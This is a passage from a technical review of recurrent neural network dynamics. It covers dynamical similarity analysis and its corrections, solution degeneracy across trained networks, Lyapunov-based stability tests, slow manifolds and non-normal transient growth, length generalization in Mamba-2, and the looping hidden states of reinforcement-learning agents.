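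The decaying rotation from the first section turned the state by 20 degrees per step and multiplied its length by 0.95. Suppose a second system shrinks the state at the same rate but turns it by 40 degrees. No choice of C makes the two matrices equal, and the smallest distance is about 0.47. If the second system turns the state by 20 degrees in the opposite direction, a reflection matches the matrices exactly and the distance is zero. DSA can therefore detect a difference in rotation speed, but like canonical correlation analysis, it treats mirror images as the same dynamics.

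Ostrow and colleagues tested DSA on 240 three-bit memory networks with the same mix of architectures and activation functions as in the 2019 study. A classifier could identify a network's architecture from shape-based distances with high accuracy, but performed close to chance with DSA distances. This result supports the 2019 finding, and DSA does not require locating fixed points.

They also distorted the activity of a ring attractor while leaving the ring closed. The DSA distance from the original stayed between 0.05 and 0.12, on a scale from 0 to π. In another test, they removed units to open the ring into a line. The DSA distance between lines with different curvature was small, but it jumped to nearly π/2 when the ends met.

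### The same path under different rules

Two systems with different dynamics can also follow the same path. Ostrow and colleagues took three models of a simple decision from Galgali and colleagues. The first has two stable points, the second has a line attractor, and the third has a single stable point to which the state always leaks back. They adjusted the inputs to the second and third models until their average trajectories matched those of the first.

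The rules below illustrate this in a system with only one number. Under each rule, the number starts at zero and moves through 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, because the inputs u compensate for the difference between the rules. The last column shows how much of a random nudge of 0.1 remains after ten steps.

| Rule | Inputs | Nudge after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| h(t+1) = 1.2h(t) + u(t) | 0.10, 0.08, 0.06, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.62 |
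| h(t+1) = h(t) + u(t) | 0.10 at every step | 0.10 |
| h(t+1) = 0.8h(t) + u(t) | 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.16, 0.18 | 0.01 |

The paths are identical, but the first rule amplifies an error, the second preserves it and the third makes it decay. Averaging over trials removes the nudges, so the averaged paths can't be used to tell the rules apart.

Ostrow and colleagues simulated 100 versions of each of the three models with internal noise. DSA separated the models almost perfectly, while a shape-based comparison of their average trajectories could not. Part of DSA's advantage came from the data, because it used 200 noisy trials per network while the shape measure used only averages. Researchers who apply DSA to a network without internal noise may have to add perturbations.

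### Corrections for coordinates and inputs

Ostrow and colleagues intended DSA to measure how close two systems are to being conjugate. Two systems with rules f and g are conjugate if there is a one-to-one matching φ between their states such that

φ(f(x)) = g(φ(x))

for every state x. In other words, taking a step and then finding the matching state gives the same result as finding the matching state first. Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, showed that DSA can get this wrong in both directions, because a rotation of the fitted matrices need not correspond to any matching of states, and a valid matching need not correspond to a rotation.

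In one of their tests, a single number moves a fixed fraction of the way towards 0.5 at every step. Describing the same system on a scale with unevenly spaced marks left its dynamics unchanged but raised the DSA distance, adjusted for matrix size, from 0 to between 0.5 and 0.8. They also constructed two idealised systems to show the opposite error, in which different dynamics look the same. One system has four fixed points and the other has six, so no one-to-one matching can exist between them, yet their exact linear descriptions differ only by a rotation.

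Their alternative, conjugacy-based similarity analysis, searches only over transformations that come from a matching of states. Its distance never exceeded about 0.08 in the test with the uneven scale, but Godara and colleagues had given it a family of candidate matchings that included the correct one. Nobody knows the right family for two trained networks with hundreds of units, so the method can't yet replace DSA there. Until then, a DSA result is more convincing when comparing the networks' fixed points leads to the same conclusion.

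Inputs cause a separate problem, since DSA can mistake a difference in input for a difference in the recurrent dynamics. Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *InputDSA*, fit x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) instead, where B describes how the input u pushes the state. A pulse of input moves the state by B, and i steps later the recurrent dynamics have turned that push into AⁱB. InputDSA looks for the rotation or reflection C that minimises

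Σᵢ ‖C A₁ⁱB₁ − A₂ⁱB₂‖²

so it compares how the two systems respond to the same pulse over time. The researchers can then use C to score the recurrent matrices and the input matrices separately.

They tested this on four simulated systems, which paired each of two recurrent matrices with each of two input matrices. Each system had 20 dimensions, only two of which were given to the method. In an example run, they measured how well the distances grouped systems with the same recurrent matrix, using a silhouette score that is 1 for perfect separation. Ordinary DSA scored 0.60 and InputDSA 0.94. InputDSA also grouped systems by their input matrix, with a score of 0.83, which ordinary DSA cannot do.

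### What makes solutions more alike

Networks show solution degeneracy when they reach the same accuracy through different internal solutions. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 vanilla networks on four tasks to find out what increases or reduces it. The tasks were flip-flop memory, sine-wave generation, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, and tracking a position from speed and direction. In the basic setup, they trained 50 networks of 128 units on each task and stopped training every network at the same error threshold.

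They measured degeneracy in three ways. For the dynamics, they averaged the DSA distance over all pairs of networks. For the weights, they reordered one network's units to match another's as closely as possible and measured the remaining difference. For behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial or the delay and measured how much the networks' errors varied.

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
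|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| Stronger feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| Larger network | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| Low-rank or sparse weights | more alike | more alike | more alike |

The researchers mostly made tasks harder by adding independent copies, for example by going from 3 bits of memory to 32. Lengthening the delay in the comparison task had the same effects, as did requiring the networks to report the size of the difference between the pulses as well as its sign. These results support Cao and Yamins's proposal that harder tasks leave fewer workable solutions.

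Feature learning may explain why the weights diverged while the dynamics converged. A network with weak feature learning solves the task mainly with the random features it started with, so its weights barely change. A harder task requires larger changes, which move networks farther from their starting points and from one another. When Huang, Singh and colleagues varied the strength of feature learning directly, stronger feature learning again made the dynamics more alike and the weights less alike. It also made behaviour on longer trials more variable, possibly because the networks had overfitted to the training trials. Networks with similar dynamics during training can therefore still behave differently on longer trials.

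All the results on dynamics depend on DSA and so share its weaknesses. The DSA settings stayed fixed within each task, but a linear fit of fixed size may describe a 32-bit network less completely than a 3-bit one, which could affect the distances. Confirming the trend with fixed points would help, at least for the smaller tasks.

Other studies found different kinds of solution even without deliberately changing the task or the training. Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, trained networks with identical settings on several tasks and found a handful of qualitatively different solutions. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) reports that only some of the trained networks stored information in the phase of an oscillation. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching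 in recurrent neural networks* (2026), networks trained to switch between rhythms developed several internal structures, although the group of units producing the slow theta rhythm stayed fairly independent of the others in most runs. Networks that share fixed points on three standard tasks may therefore not share a solution on another task.

### Solutions that ordinary training misses

Even when all the networks trained on a task share their dynamics, other solutions may exist. Researchers have found that training tends to produce networks with a few simple structures, such as fixed points and limit cycles, and to reuse them where possible. In *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) looked for solutions that training tends to miss because of this "simplicity bias".

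They first trained a reference network in the usual way. They then trained a second network to do the task while making its activity a poor predictor of the reference network's activity. Its loss was

task error + λ S

where S is the share of the reference activity that a linear map from the new network's activity can predict, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They could repeat the process with a third network, penalised for resembling either of the first two.

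The penalty ignores the part of the activity that determines the output, because two networks that give the same answers must agree there. It is based on how well the new network's activity predicts the reference activity. If it used the opposite direction, a new network could keep the penalty low by copying the reference solution in a few dimensions and filling the rest with irrelevant activity, which the reference activity would not predict. With the direction used, the penalty for such a copy stays high because the new activity still predicts all of the reference activity.

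For context-dependent integration, Qian and Pehlevan trained ten ordinary networks at each of four scales of initial weights. All 40 had the familiar solution, with one line of slow points for each cue. The penalised network instead had oscillating trajectories and unstable fixed points, which it did not directly use to store the running total. Its trajectories had different shapes for the two cues, whereas those of the ordinary networks lay in separate regions of state space. DSA placed the penalised networks much farther from the ordinary ones than the ordinary ones were from each other.

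In the three-bit memory task, the penalised networks stored the bits without fixed-point attractors. Across all the tasks, they tended to keep information in patterns of activity that changed over time. Some did better than ordinary networks in difficult or unfamiliar conditions.

These networks show that other solutions exist and that gradient descent can find them when something pushes it away from the usual one. This weakens the inference from "every network we trained has a line attractor" to "the task requires a line attractor", but it doesn't establish how common the other solutions are or whether a brain would use one.

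### Rewards and correct answers

The training method can also favour one solution over another. In supervised learning, training reduces the difference between the network's output and the correct answer. In reinforcement learning, the network tries actions and learns from the rewards. *Emergence of hybrid computational dynamics through reinforcement learning* (Kononov, Pospelov and colleagues, 2025) compares the two methods on a decision version of context-dependent integration and on a simpler task without the cue. All the networks were vanilla networks with ReLU units. Supervised learning used a cross-entropy loss, and reinforcement learning used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm.

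To classify the dynamics, they left the stimulus on for a long time and watched where the state settled. Supervised networks almost always settled at a fixed point. Networks trained with rewards often settled into quasi-periodic motion, which combines rhythms in a pattern that never exactly repeats. This was most common when the signals were weak and the correct choice was hard to tell. Widening the range of the initial weights also made it much more common, but had almost no effect on supervised networks.

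The reward-trained networks still used one fixed point per answer to hold the final choice. Their groups for evidence favouring each answer were about the same size, whereas those in supervised networks were usually unequal.

Kononov and colleagues attribute these differences to exploration driven by rewards. Their experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because it compares two complete training procedures, PPO and a supervised one, that differ in more than the presence of rewards. PPO also updates the weights using gradients, so the experiment doesn't compare learning with and without them. An attractor that appears under a prolonged stimulus may matter little in a trial that ends before the network's state reaches it. The oscillations appeared alongside better performance, but this doesn't establish that they contributed to it. A direct test would suppress the oscillations in a trained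 network and measure whether its decisions got worse.

Huang, Ostrow and colleagues applied InputDSA to networks trained with deep reinforcement learning and found that the high-performing networks had similar dynamics, while the dynamics of the low-performing ones were more diverse. A comparison that includes poorly trained networks may therefore overestimate how many good solutions there are.

### What agreement implies about a brain

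If thousands of networks with different architectures share a property, a brain that does the same task might share it too, so the property is a good prediction to test. But finding it in a brain would do little to show which architecture the brain resembles, because they all have it. Maheswaranathan and colleagues point out that properties that vary between architectures are more useful for that purpose. For example, a line attractor in a brain recording would fit all four of their architectures, whereas the number of modes that hold the running total might help distinguish a vanilla network from a gated one.

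Agreement among many networks can also make a result seem more certain than it is. The 2,880 networks for a given task all learned by gradient descent from the same kind of error signal, so they share any biases of that procedure. Training another thousand the same way would reduce uncertainty about what gradient descent produces, but not about what evolution and learning produce in an animal.

There is already some evidence of a mismatch between trained networks and brains. Qian and Pehlevan note that networks trained on simple memory tasks usually store information in stable states, while brain recordings often show memory activity that keeps changing. They also cite Pagan and colleagues, who trained a large population of networks on a context-dependent decision task and found that the networks covered only one small part of the range of solutions compatible with neural data.

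Differences between networks can be more useful to an experimenter than similarities, because they suggest rival hypotheses. In the one-number example above, recordings of the average path could not distinguish the three rules, but a small nudge could. Experimenters do not always need to stimulate the brain, because natural variation between trials may provide the nudges. Turner and colleagues also found that a network's activity on ordinary training stimuli partly predicted its class of solution.

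Experimenters could also choose tasks that can be solved in fewer ways. Huang, Singh and colleagues suggest giving animals an additional sub-task during training, because requiring a second output made their networks more alike. The effect may not carry over to animals, which have already learned many other things before they start a laboratory task. Only recordings can show whether different animals share dynamics and which training method best matches monkey data.

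## Testing stability by perturbation

In the one-number example from the previous section, three rules produced the same path but responded differently to a nudge. A clean projection can hide a similar difference. Suppose a network's state circles at radius 1 in the plane of the first two principal components, while errors in a third direction grow by 5% per step (an eigenvalue of 1.05). An error of one millionth in that direction would reach 0.00013 after 100 steps, too small to see in a plot or noticeably affect the variance. By step 300 it would be about 2.3, more than twice the circle's radius.

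Recorded trajectories also visit only a small part of state space. *Complexity without chaos* (2012) describes ten random networks that learned to reproduce one of their own trajectories reliably. Training stopped nearby runs from diverging exponentially along the learned trajectory. But outside the training window, eight of the networks were chaotic and two settled into limit cycles, which a plot of the learned trajectory alone would not have shown.

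### The gap between two runs

To test stability directly, a researcher can copy the network partway through a run, shift the copy's hidden state by a tiny amount, and continue both runs with the same inputs. If the gap between the two states is d(0) at first and d(K) after K steps, the finite-time Lyapunov exponent is

λ = (1/K) ln(d(K)/d(0))

If the gap shrinks tenfold in 100 steps, λ = ln(0.1)/100, or about −0.023 per step, and if it grows tenfold in the same time, λ is about +0.023. Li and colleagues tested trained agents using this kind of measure over 1,000 steps.

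*KPFlow* (2025) contrasts such exponents with the eigenvalues at a fixed point. Researchers compute the exponent along a trajectory, so they can use it even when the state never comes near a fixed point.

In a chaotic network, the gap stops growing once it is as large as the region the state moves in, so a long run underestimates the exponent. In a stable network, the gap eventually becomes too small to distinguish from rounding error. If it starts at 10⁻⁶ and shrinks tenfold every 100 steps, it reaches 10⁻¹⁶, roughly the limit of double-precision arithmetic, after 1,000 steps. The usual remedy is to rescale the gap to its original size at every step and average the logarithms of the growth factors. *Toward Practical Equilibrium Propagation* (2025) does this over 500 steps.

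The result also depends on the input. In *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020) drove random networks with fluctuating input and found that stronger input lowered the largest Lyapunov exponent until the chaos disappeared. The input pushed more units onto the flat ends of the tanh function, where a small nudge has little effect. A network that is stable while it receives its usual input may therefore be chaotic without it.

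### The full Lyapunov spectrum

A single pair of runs usually gives the largest exponent, because the fastest-growing part of a random nudge soon dominates the gap between the runs. A network of N units has N exponents, which together form its Lyapunov spectrum. The exponents are computed from the product of the Jacobians along the trajectory, since a small nudge d becomes J(T)…J(2)J(1)d after T steps.

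Multiplying the matrices directly doesn't work for long runs. If one direction grows by a factor of 1.1 per step and another shrinks by a factor of 0.5, the total factors after 100 steps are about 14,000 and 8 × 10⁻³¹. A computer that keeps 16 digits can lose the smaller one entirely. *Theory of gating in recurrent neural networks* (2020) and Engelken and colleagues avoid this problem with a standard procedure:

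1. Run the network until its activity settles into its usual pattern, then choose N perpendicular vectors of length 1.
2. Multiply the vectors by the Jacobian at the current state.
3. Use a QR decomposition to split the result into a new set of perpendicular unit vectors, Q, and a triangular matrix, R, whose diagonal entries are the stretching factors.
4. Add the logarithm of each stretching factor to a running total, and repeat from step 2 with Q.
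5. Divide each total by the number of steps.

In the example, this gives exponents of 0.095 and −0.693. The computation per step grows roughly with the cube of N, but a researcher who needs only the leading exponents can track fewer vectors. *On Lyapunov Exponents for RNNs* (2020) keeps the calculation short by using 100 steps and averaging over ten input sequences.

In a network that runs without input, a stable fixed point has only negative Lyapunov exponents, and chaos has at least one positive exponent. An attracting limit cycle typically has one exponent of zero, because a nudge along the cycle changes only the phase, and the rest are negative. Engelken and colleagues found this pattern in a 200-unit network trained to produce a sine wave, which had been chaotic before training. A ring attractor also has an exponent of zero, so the spectrum alone cannot distinguish it from a limit cycle.

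The spectrum can also be used to estimate the attractor's dimension. One adds the exponents from the largest down while the sum stays at or above zero. The dimension is the number of exponents added, plus their sum divided by the absolute value of the next exponent. With exponents of 0.1, 0 and −0.4, the first two add up to 0.1, so the dimension is 2 + 0.1/0.4 = 2.25. Engelken and colleagues warn that estimates based on PCA can be too high or too low. For example, a limit cycle is one-dimensional even if it winds through ten principal components.

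Lyapunov exponents describe only how a network responds to very small perturbations. The one-unit memory from the section on fixed points has an exponent of about −1.8 at its stable state of 0.96, so small errors vanish within a few steps, but a push that takes the state below zero flips the stored bit permanently. Engelken and colleagues note that trained networks often have several stable states, so the paired runs are worth repeating with larger gaps.

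### One memory under four disturbances

A network can withstand a nudge to its state but fail when the disturbance comes from its inputs, its weights or the length of the run. A memory that holds one number shows the differences:

h(t+1) = a h(t) + x(t)

With a = 1, it stores the sum of its inputs indefinitely. A nudge of 0.1 to the state neither grows nor shrinks, so the stored value stays wrong by 0.1.

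Noise in the input is worse because new errors arrive at every step. If these errors are independent with standard deviation s, the typical accumulated error is 10s after 100 steps and 100s after 10,000. Setting a = 0.99 would keep the typical error below about 7s, but the stored value would halve every 69 steps.

A small change to the weight also matters. With a = 0.999, the stored value halves in about 693 steps, and with a = 1.001 it doubles in about the same time. This drift is easy to miss in a short test, because with a = 0.999 the network loses only 10% of the value in 100 steps, compared with 86% in 2,000.

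Noise can also move the resting states of a nonlinear network. A ReLU unit with zero input outputs zero, but adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the input raises the average output to 0.40. *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs* (2026) uses shifts of this kind to explain why some trained networks perform better with noise than without it. Removing noise from a trained network therefore also perturbs it, and may not improve its answers.

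### What networks build instead of a perfect line

In *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024) studied what remains of a line or ring attractor after a small change to the weights destroys it. One of their examples has two units that inhibit each other, in continuous time:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − x₂)
dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − x₁)

Every state with x₁ + x₂ = 1 and both values positive is a resting state. These states form a line along which the network can store a number. The eigenvalue is 0 along the line and −2 across it.

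Weakening both inhibitory weights from 1 to 0.99 changes the eigenvalues to −0.01 and −1.99 and leaves the midpoint of the line as the only fixed point. Stored values drift towards it, and their distance from it halves every 69 time units. If the weights are 1.01 instead, the midpoint repels the state, which drifts towards one end of the line. In both cases, the state returns to the line about 200 times faster than it drifts along it, so the memory still works for a while.

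Ságodi and colleagues use a theorem by Fenichel to show that this happens generally. If a bounded line, ring or surface of resting states attracts nearby states strongly enough, a small change to the dynamics leaves behind a "slow manifold", a nearby set of the same shape that still attracts the state. Movement along it is slow, and its fastest speed limits the average memory error:

average error after t steps ≤ t × fastest drift per step

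A remembered angle that drifts by at most 0.001 radians per step can drift by at most 0.256 radians, or about 15 degrees, over 256 steps.

They then trained networks to track a heading from its rate of turning, or to remember the direction of a target. They used vanilla networks with three activation functions, LSTMs and GRUs, with 64, 128 or 256 units, and trained ten networks for each combination. All the solutions had a slow manifold of the right shape. Most had a ring on which stable fixed points alternated with saddles, and some had slow limit cycles instead.

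The headings stayed accurate over the 256 steps used in training, but networks that performed equally well at step 256 could differ greatly later. On a ring of fixed points, each stored angle eventually drifts to a stable point. With four evenly spaced stable points, the average final error would be 22.5 degrees, and with 12 it would be 7.5 degrees. The errors Ságodi and colleagues measured were roughly inversely proportional to the number of fixed points, as this calculation predicts. With a limit cycle on the ring, the error can eventually reach 180 degrees.

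These results help explain why a line attractor is a useful description even though a trained network almost never contains an exact one. However, the experimental setup favoured this kind of solution. Ságodi and colleagues trained the networks with noise in the hidden state, which encourages attraction towards the ring, and with a linear output, which they acknowledge may exclude memories based on oscillations.

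The network's design can slow the drift. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) reports a maximum drift speed of 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ in networks that use divisive normalisation, which scales each unit's activity by the activity of a group. The result was consistent across random seeds and network sizes.

### Growth before decay

To see how a disturbance can grow before it decays, take

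J = [0.9, 5; 0, 0.8]

with eigenvalues of 0.9 and 0.8. A nudge of (0, 1) becomes (5, 0.8), then (8.5, 0.64), and reaches a size of about 13.5 after six steps. It takes 38 steps to become smaller than it was at the start. A nudge of (1, 0), by contrast, shrinks by 10% at every step.

The growth occurs because the second coordinate feeds strongly into the first, which decays slowly. If the 5 were 0, the eigenvalues would be the same but no nudge would grow. *Coding with transient trajectories in recurrent neural networks* (2018) shows that in a two-unit system with fixed eigenvalues, the maximum growth increases linearly with a measure of this asymmetry when the asymmetry is large. Matrices whose eigenvectors are not perpendicular are called non-normal.

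The length of the test can therefore change its result. For the nudge of (0, 1), the finite-time exponent is +0.43 over six steps and −0.066 over 100, and it approaches −0.105 as the run gets longer. All three values are correct, but the first matters most if the network has to produce its output after six steps.

After t steps, a disturbance is at most κρᵗ times its original size, where ρ is the largest eigenvalue magnitude and κ measures how far the eigenvectors are from perpendicular (κ = 1 when they are perpendicular). In the example, κ is about 100, so the limit after six steps is 53, well above the actual 13.5. *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (2026) applies the formula to training and calculates that with κ = 1,000 and ρ = 0.99, amplification could last about 700 steps without being detectable from the eigenvalues.

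Some non-normality seems common in trained recurrent networks. *Different eigenvalue distributions encode the same temporal tasks in recurrent neural networks* (2020) found at least slight non-normality in every network after training, including those that started with normal matrices. Transient growth isn't always harmful. *Transient amplification in balanced neural networks* (2020) lists proposals that brains use it to amplify weak signals.

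Random nudges can miss the direction in which a nudge grows most, especially in a large network. In a network of 100 units, a random nudge typically has only about a tenth of its length along any given direction. A researcher can instead multiply the Jacobians over the period of interest and take the singular value decomposition of the product. The largest singular value is the greatest possible growth, and the matching input direction is the nudge that produces it. The researcher can then run the full network with that nudge to see whether the state moves into another basin.

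### Noise and penalties during training

Adding noise to the hidden state during training exposes the network to errors that it must learn to correct. In *Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lim, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021) showed mathematically that the noise acts like an extra penalty that favours more stable dynamics. The networks they trained with noise were also more robust to disturbances in the input.

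Training with noise can change a network's solution as well as stabilise it. *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2023) reports that networks trained without noise to produce a sine wave could rely on marginally stable or chaotic activity. Training with noise removed those solutions and led to a limit cycle that the noise barely disturbed.

A memory can be stable even if some errors don't shrink. *Short term memory by transient oscillatory dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2020) describes networks that compared two frequencies, holding the first in a fading oscillation. Those trained with noise tolerated more noise than was used in training. A shift along the trajectory did little harm because it left the amplitude of the oscillation unchanged. That shift would still appear as an error in the gap between two runs, so researchers should also measure whether the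 output changes.

Stability also depends on the training algorithm. Engelken and colleagues trained 500-unit networks to produce an oscillation of changing frequency after an input pulse. The most stable networks were trained with full-FORCE, which adjusts all the recurrent weights to match the activity of a teacher network. Their largest Lyapunov exponent was more negative than that of networks trained with ordinary gradient descent or with FORCE, which makes only a rank-one change to the weights.

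A penalty on the weights can guarantee stability. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (2025) penalises a recurrent weight matrix if its spectral norm, the most it can stretch any vector, exceeds 1. In a simple tanh network with a norm of 0.98, the gap between two runs with the same input shrinks by at least 2% per step, whatever its initial size, which also rules out transient growth. The two-by-two matrix above has a norm of about 5.1, even though its eigenvalues are below 1.

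The guarantee seriously limits memory, because two runs that begin with different stored bits must also converge. After 100 steps, at most 13% of the original gap remains. The network can't hold a bit indefinitely, so the penalty suits tasks in which old inputs should stop mattering.

Strong stability can also make long memories harder to learn. Gradient descent sends error signals backwards through the same product of Jacobians that determines the Lyapunov spectrum. With an exponent of −0.023, a signal shrinks tenfold for every 100 steps it travels back. Engelken and colleagues therefore recommend starting training with many exponents close to zero. *Between Amnesia and Chaos* (2026) studies the same conflict in networks of damped oscillators, which need enough damping to prevent chaos but not so much that it erases the memory. As the damping increased from 0.005 to 0.6, the largest exponent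 fell from +0.23 to −0.028, crossing zero at a damping of about 0.12.

### Runs longer than those in training

The timing of a task influences which dynamics a network learns. In *Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs*, Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues (2025) trained networks to stay silent for a delay and then respond. Some networks used slow points to wait, and others used part of a limit cycle. Both mechanisms worked within the trial, but afterwards the networks with slow points settled into steady activity while those with limit cycles kept repeating the sequence.

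Longer delays and higher learning rates favoured limit cycles. Adding a 30-millisecond period after the response also made them much more common, so a minor choice in task design can determine what a network does after the trial ends. In a simplified mathematical model, the highest learning rate that could produce slow points fell with the fourth to fifth power of the delay, so doubling the delay would reduce it by a factor of 16 to 32. Kurtkaya and colleagues also trained more than 35,000 networks to test how delays affect learning.

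Long runs also cause problems in modern language models with a recurrent state. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, examined Mamba-2, whose official versions were trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words). Predictions often became much worse beyond that length. In a version with 130 million parameters, the standard deviation of the state was almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at position 2,048.

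They propose that the models fail because long sequences lead to states that training never covered. Paired runs could miss this failure, since two nearby states can stay close together while both drift into unfamiliar territory. To test the idea, they briefly trained the models further from different starting states:

| Starting state | Effect on predictions for long sequences |
|---|---|
| Independent random noise | slight improvement at 370 million parameters, none at 780 million or 1.3 billion |
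| Noise matched to the mean and variance of final states | large improvement at 370 and 780 million, failure at 1.3 billion |
| Final state from another sequence | success at all three sizes |

After only 100 training steps with final states from other sequences, the models could handle 32,000 tokens, although the training sequences were no longer than before. This supports the paper's explanation and suggests that realistic disturbances are more useful in training than arbitrary noise. The models had larger states at almost every position after this training, so the size of the state was not the main problem.

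A model could predict long sequences well by ignoring everything except recent text, so better predictions do not establish that it remembers more. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu therefore also tested memory directly, by training small Mamba-2 models to copy sequences of 50 to 100 tokens and testing them on sequences of 300. Starting training sequences from the final states of other sequences raised the share of characters copied correctly from 27% to 47%.

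## Trained agents acting in an environment

Most of the perturbation tests in the previous section give both copies of a network the same inputs. This is harder to arrange for an agent, because its actions affect what it observes next. If a nudge to one copy's hidden state changes even one action, the two soon observe different things, and the gap between the copies then depends on the environment as well as the network.

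A cycle in an agent's hidden state is similarly ambiguous. The network may contain an oscillator, or it may only be following a cycle outside it through its sensors. The agent's body may swing by itself, as a pendulum does, or the environment may repeat the same events. A cycle can also require both the network and what it controls, as in Ger and Barak's task, where neither the network nor the mass oscillated alone.

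A researcher can distinguish these cases by holding the network's input constant and watching the hidden state, or by holding the agent's actions constant and watching the body and environment.

| Source of the cycle | Hidden state with constant input | Body and environment with constant actions |
|---|---|---|
| Network | keeps cycling | stop cycling |
| Body or environment | stops cycling | keep cycling |
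| Coupling between them | stops cycling | stop cycling |

The constant input should resemble what the agent normally observes, since the network's dynamics depend on it.

### A loop without an oscillator

A network can pass several tests for a limit cycle without producing any rhythm of its own. Take two units that are not connected to each other:

h₁(t+1) = 0.5h₁(t) + x(t)
h₂(t+1) = 0.8h₂(t) + x(t)

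Let the input x be 1 on every fourth step and 0 otherwise. From any starting state, the network settles into the cycle (0.13, 0.87), (1.07, 1.69), (0.53, 1.36), (0.27, 1.08) and back to (0.13, 0.87). Plotting one unit against the other gives a thin closed loop. Over four steps, a nudge to the first unit shrinks by a factor of 16, and a nudge to the second by a factor of about 2.4. Both Lyapunov exponents are negative (−0.69 and −0.22), so the loop is stable. If the input stays constant instead, each unit settles at a fixed value.

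### Earlier agents

In *Dynamical Motor Control Learned with Deep Deterministic Policy Gradient*, Shi, Sun and Li (2018) trained a network of 100 units to move a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. At the first time step, the network received the arm's starting state, the target and a number identifying any force field that would push on the arm. It received no further input, including feedback from the arm, so it had to generate all 25 steps of muscle commands from its own dynamics.

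The controller network learned by trial and error. A second network, called the critic, learned to estimate the reward that would follow each action, and training changed the controller's weights to raise this estimate. Earlier recurrent models of reaching had needed examples of good muscle commands to copy.

The trained arm made fairly straight reaches. In the jPCA projection, the hidden state rotated at the same frequency for every reach direction, and the rotation captured 52% of the variance on average. With no feedback, this rotation could come only from the recurrent connections and the starting state. But the fitted rate was 0.138 radians per step, so the state turned only about 200 degrees during a whole reach. That is too little to show that the network could sustain an oscillation, and Shi and colleagues report no comparison with surrogate data.

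Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019), in *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, trained an agent with a far more complex body and constant feedback. Their simulated rat had 38 controllable degrees of freedom, a camera on its head and touch sensors in its paws. A single network learned to run over gaps, collect orbs in a maze, climb out of a hilly bowl, and touch an orb twice with 800 milliseconds between touches. It received no task cue, so it had to identify the task from the camera images.

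The network had a core LSTM, which learned to predict rewards, and one or more policy LSTMs, which chose the movements. Activity in core units typically changed over 1 to 10 seconds, and in policy units over less than a second. Core activity differed between tasks, while policy activity overlapped more, particularly when two tasks used the same movements. PCA on all the units together could therefore have mixed slow, task-related activity with fast, body-related activity.

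During the double touch, units in each layer became active one after another. Merel and colleagues displayed this by sorting the units by when their activity peaked. This sorting produces a diagonal band even for random bumps of activity. Checking the order in separate trials would show whether the sequence was real.

In *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes*, Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train recurrent agents to find the source of an odour in simulated turbulent air. The agents behaved much like flying insects. Their networks learned to compute variables relevant to the task, and the population activity had distinct dynamic structures. The researchers also proposed a testable explanation of how insects track a plume when the wind changes direction. Turbulence breaks up an odour irregularly, so this task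 contrasts usefully with tasks where the agent observes the same sequence repeatedly.

### Loops in mazes and games

Li and colleagues investigated whether very different recurrent agents develop the same kind of dynamics. They used vanilla RNNs, GRUs and Mamba, the model whose failures on long texts were described in the previous section. They trained the agents with PPO, which follows gradients, or with evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and favour those that work better.

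In one task, the agent had to find a goal in a randomly generated maze on a 10 × 10 grid while seeing only the 3 × 3 area around it. The other tasks came from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games with randomly generated levels. Each trial consisted of several episodes in the same maze or level. After each episode, the agent returned to the start but kept its hidden state, so it could use what it had learned about the route.

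After a few episodes, the agents settled on a route and repeated it. PCA then showed the hidden state tracing a closed loop once per episode. Li and colleagues present such loops from eight Procgen games, covering all three architectures and both training methods. After one period, the full hidden state returned to within about 10⁻⁵ of its starting point, so the loops were not an artefact of projection.

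They then estimated the finite-time Lyapunov exponent by comparing pairs of runs over 1,000 steps. They did this for GRUs trained on mazes with evolution strategies, and for GRUs and Mamba models trained on the game Jumper with PPO. The exponents were mostly negative in the trained agents and positive in untrained ones. They did not report this test for vanilla networks, so the evidence of stability is weaker for those networks.

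They also calculated the Jacobian at 50 points along one GRU's loop in a maze. Every eigenvalue indicated decay. But the calculation left out the inputs, and stable eigenvalues do not rule out temporary growth.

### Why repeated episodes produce cycles

Repeated episodes provide a simple explanation for the loops. Suppose the input repeats every T steps. Suppose also that any two hidden states in some region of state space stay in that region when they receive the same input, and that each step multiplies the distance between them by at most λ < 1. One full period then multiplies the distance by at most λᵀ.

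By Banach's fixed-point theorem, a rule that brings all points closer together in this way has exactly one fixed point. The change over a whole period is such a rule, so exactly one hidden state in the region returns to itself after T steps. The trajectory through that state is a closed loop, and every other trajectory in the region approaches it. With λ = 0.99 and episodes of 50 steps, the distance to the loop falls by about 40% per episode and is below 1% of its original value after ten episodes.

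Li and colleagues suggest that the repeating input, which they call a "periodically kicked drive", may cause the cycles. The proof does not depend on training or on the task, so it applies equally to the two unconnected units above. Any network in which small disturbances fade while the input repeats should therefore show a closed loop and a negative exponent.

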